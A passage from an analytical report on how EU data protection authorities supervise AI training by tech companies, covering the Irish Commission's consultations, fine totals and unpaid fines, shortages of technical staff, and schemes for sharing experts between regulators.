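Meta and LinkedIn changed which data went into their models, while OpenAI and Etsy mostly changed what they told users. In the OpenAI case, the Commission reviewed a demonstration of the system as well as documents. But the company operates the system in a demonstration, so it is weaker evidence than a test the authority runs itself.

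The most important result may be that several companies have committed not to train AI on private messages they obtained through AI agents and similar tools, which they had planned to do. The Data Protection Commission announced this on 4 December 2026 in its *DPC statement on AI agents*, which also states that such training does not comply with the GDPR.

### Is consultation too friendly?

That statement doesn't name the companies, so users can't tell whether their e-mail provider has made the commitment, and journalists can't check whether the provider is keeping it. The same problem affects much of this work. A formal inquiry ends in a decision that a company can appeal and that the Commission usually publishes in some form. In cross-border cases, the other authorities can also object to the draft decision. A recommendation has none of these safeguards, and the people whose data are at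 stake have no part in the discussion.

Consultation may also favour companies because an authority that has spent months improving a product may find it awkward to declare the product unlawful a year later. In 2021 noyb accused the Commission of helping Facebook work out a legal basis for its advertising in confidential meetings before the GDPR applied. The European Data Protection Board later rejected that legal basis.

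The Commission has some protection against this. Privacy Laws & Business' *New responsibilities increase DPA workloads* reports that the Commission's supervision team works separately from the staff who handle complaints and inquiries. The Commission says it has not approved Meta's or LinkedIn's training or found it compliant, so it remains free to investigate. It required both companies to report on how well their safeguards work, but these reports are the companies' own assessments, and the public can't compare them with the systems.

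The best argument for consultation is that it can change a company's plans before training starts. LinkedIn told the Commission about its plan in March 2025 and intended to start in November, so the changes came before any training. Michael Veale waited seven years for a draft decision on Facebook, long enough for a company to train several generations of models on disputed data. Companies also have a reason to disclose plans early if they expect advice rather than a fine.

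The Commission started 200 of its 352 engagements with technology companies in 2025, so consultation doesn't always depend on companies coming forward. Consultation seems a sensible way to prevent foreseeable problems, but a poor substitute for an inquiry once people have been harmed. The Commission could answer part of the criticism by publishing each recommendation, with trade secrets removed, when the product launches.

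### Fines issued and fines paid

Data protection authorities issued €1,145,760,374 in fines in 2025, according to the text of the EDPB's annual report, but the table beside it adds up to €1,160,958,216. The difference is close to the €15.3 million listed for Poland, so the lower figure may come from an earlier version of the table that left out most of the Polish fines.

Neither figure is very informative about a typical case. The table lists more than 2,100 fines, but Ireland and France account for about 88% of the money, and the TikTok fine alone for 46%. Slovakia issued 542 fines, averaging less than €900.

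The sum also includes fines imposed under laws other than the GDPR. The CNIL imposed most of France's €487 million under separate French rules, fining Google €325 million over cookies and advertising in e-mail accounts, and Shein €150 million over cookies.

Companies had paid less than half of one percent of the Irish Commission's fines by September 2026. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) puts the total fines at about €4.5 billion, of which the Commission had collected barely €20 million. A court has to confirm an Irish fine before it becomes payable, so a company that appeals can keep the money for years.

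An unpaid fine may still be valid, and we can infer little from the Irish share about countries with other rules. There appears to be no EU-wide figure for the share of fines that companies have paid or the share that courts have overturned. Courts have annulled some, including the Italian fine against OpenAI. The Board was a party to 15 court cases in 2025, mostly because companies had asked courts to annul its binding decisions. Some of these cases have been open since 2022 or 2023.

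Larger fines don't pay for more inspectors either, at least in Ireland, because the state funds the Commission and keeps any fines that the courts confirm.

### Too few people who can read the evidence

The best account of authorities' capacity is still the 2024 interview study by the EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA. Interviewees in only six countries thought that their authority had enough staff for its mandatory tasks. Those in almost ten countries stressed that there were too few IT experts, and one interviewee's authority had two.

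Hiring is difficult because authorities often have to follow civil service pay rules. Interviewees at eight or more authorities said IT specialists trained there and then left for better-paid private jobs. Some authorities also couldn't buy portable forensic devices for on-site investigations, and two could investigate only in the capital because travel cost too much.

These complaints are consistent across countries and match the authorities' own answers to the European Data Protection Board in 2023, when 23 of them reported too few staff and 20 too little money. However, they are opinions from people whose employers would benefit from larger budgets. At two authorities, legal officers said they could not open certain investigations for lack of resources, while their managers thought resources were sufficient.

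Ireland's Data Protection Commission employed 295 people at the end of 2025, 40% more than two years earlier. Its staff had grown from 210 to 251 during 2024, according to GRC Report's *Irish DPC Report Shows Continued AI Scrutiny*. Its 2025 budget was €29.12 million, about €1 million more than the year before.

The workload grew faster than the staff in 2025. New cases, which include requests for advice as well as complaints, rose by 45% to 16,160, and the Commission closed 11,734. Many complainants used AI, which made their submissions longer and more complex. The total number of staff doesn't show how many could review source code or test a model. Ireland has more reason than most countries to employ people with these skills, because it supervises so many technology companies.

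### Sharing experts

Authorities can deal with the shortage by sharing specialists. The European Data Protection Board runs a Support Pool of Experts, which hires outsiders for projects that several authorities can use. In 2025 the Board published the results of seven projects and started nine more. These projects included a study of methods for detecting bias in AI and a new version of the Board's website auditing tool that lets colleagues share audits. Most of the published projects produced reports, training material or software. These help an inspector prepare, but the authority's own staff still have to examine the system.

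The Board also trains staff. In October 2025, 50 people from 24 countries attended its course on auditing AI. One workshop covered how to analyze software development kits like those in Glovo's app for riders. French officials and staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor described their audits of AI models.

Authorities can also help each other with individual cases. In 2025 they recorded 376 formal requests for assistance and about 4,200 voluntary ones. Article 62 of the GDPR allows joint operations, in which one authority's staff take part in an investigation in another country. The visiting staff can use investigative powers there if the host country's law permits it. A small authority could use a joint operation to borrow a code reviewer for a week. The Board's cooperation statistics for 2025 don't include a number for joint operations, so it is hard to tell how often they happen.

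Some authorities have created specialist units. In 2023, the Dutch authority set up a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. It studies risks across sectors, publishes regular reports and helps Dutch regulators agree on a common approach. This can save regulators from each working out how to assess the same kind of system, but coordination alone doesn't supply a team for a particular inspection. The European Data Protection Supervisor has a new AI unit, which has mapped the EU institutions' use of AI, according to the Supervisor's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Supervisor has also started a pilot in which institutions can test systems under its guidance before using them.

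France's PEReN, founded in 2020, employs data scientists and engineers who work for several regulators. Sharing staff makes sense for skills that each regulator needs only occasionally, and a central team can offer more varied technical work than a single authority with two IT experts. But PEReN is part of the government, and a data protection authority has to be independent of the government. If the CNIL investigated a ministry's software with PEReN's help, it would be wise to have CNIL staff choose the tests and check the results.
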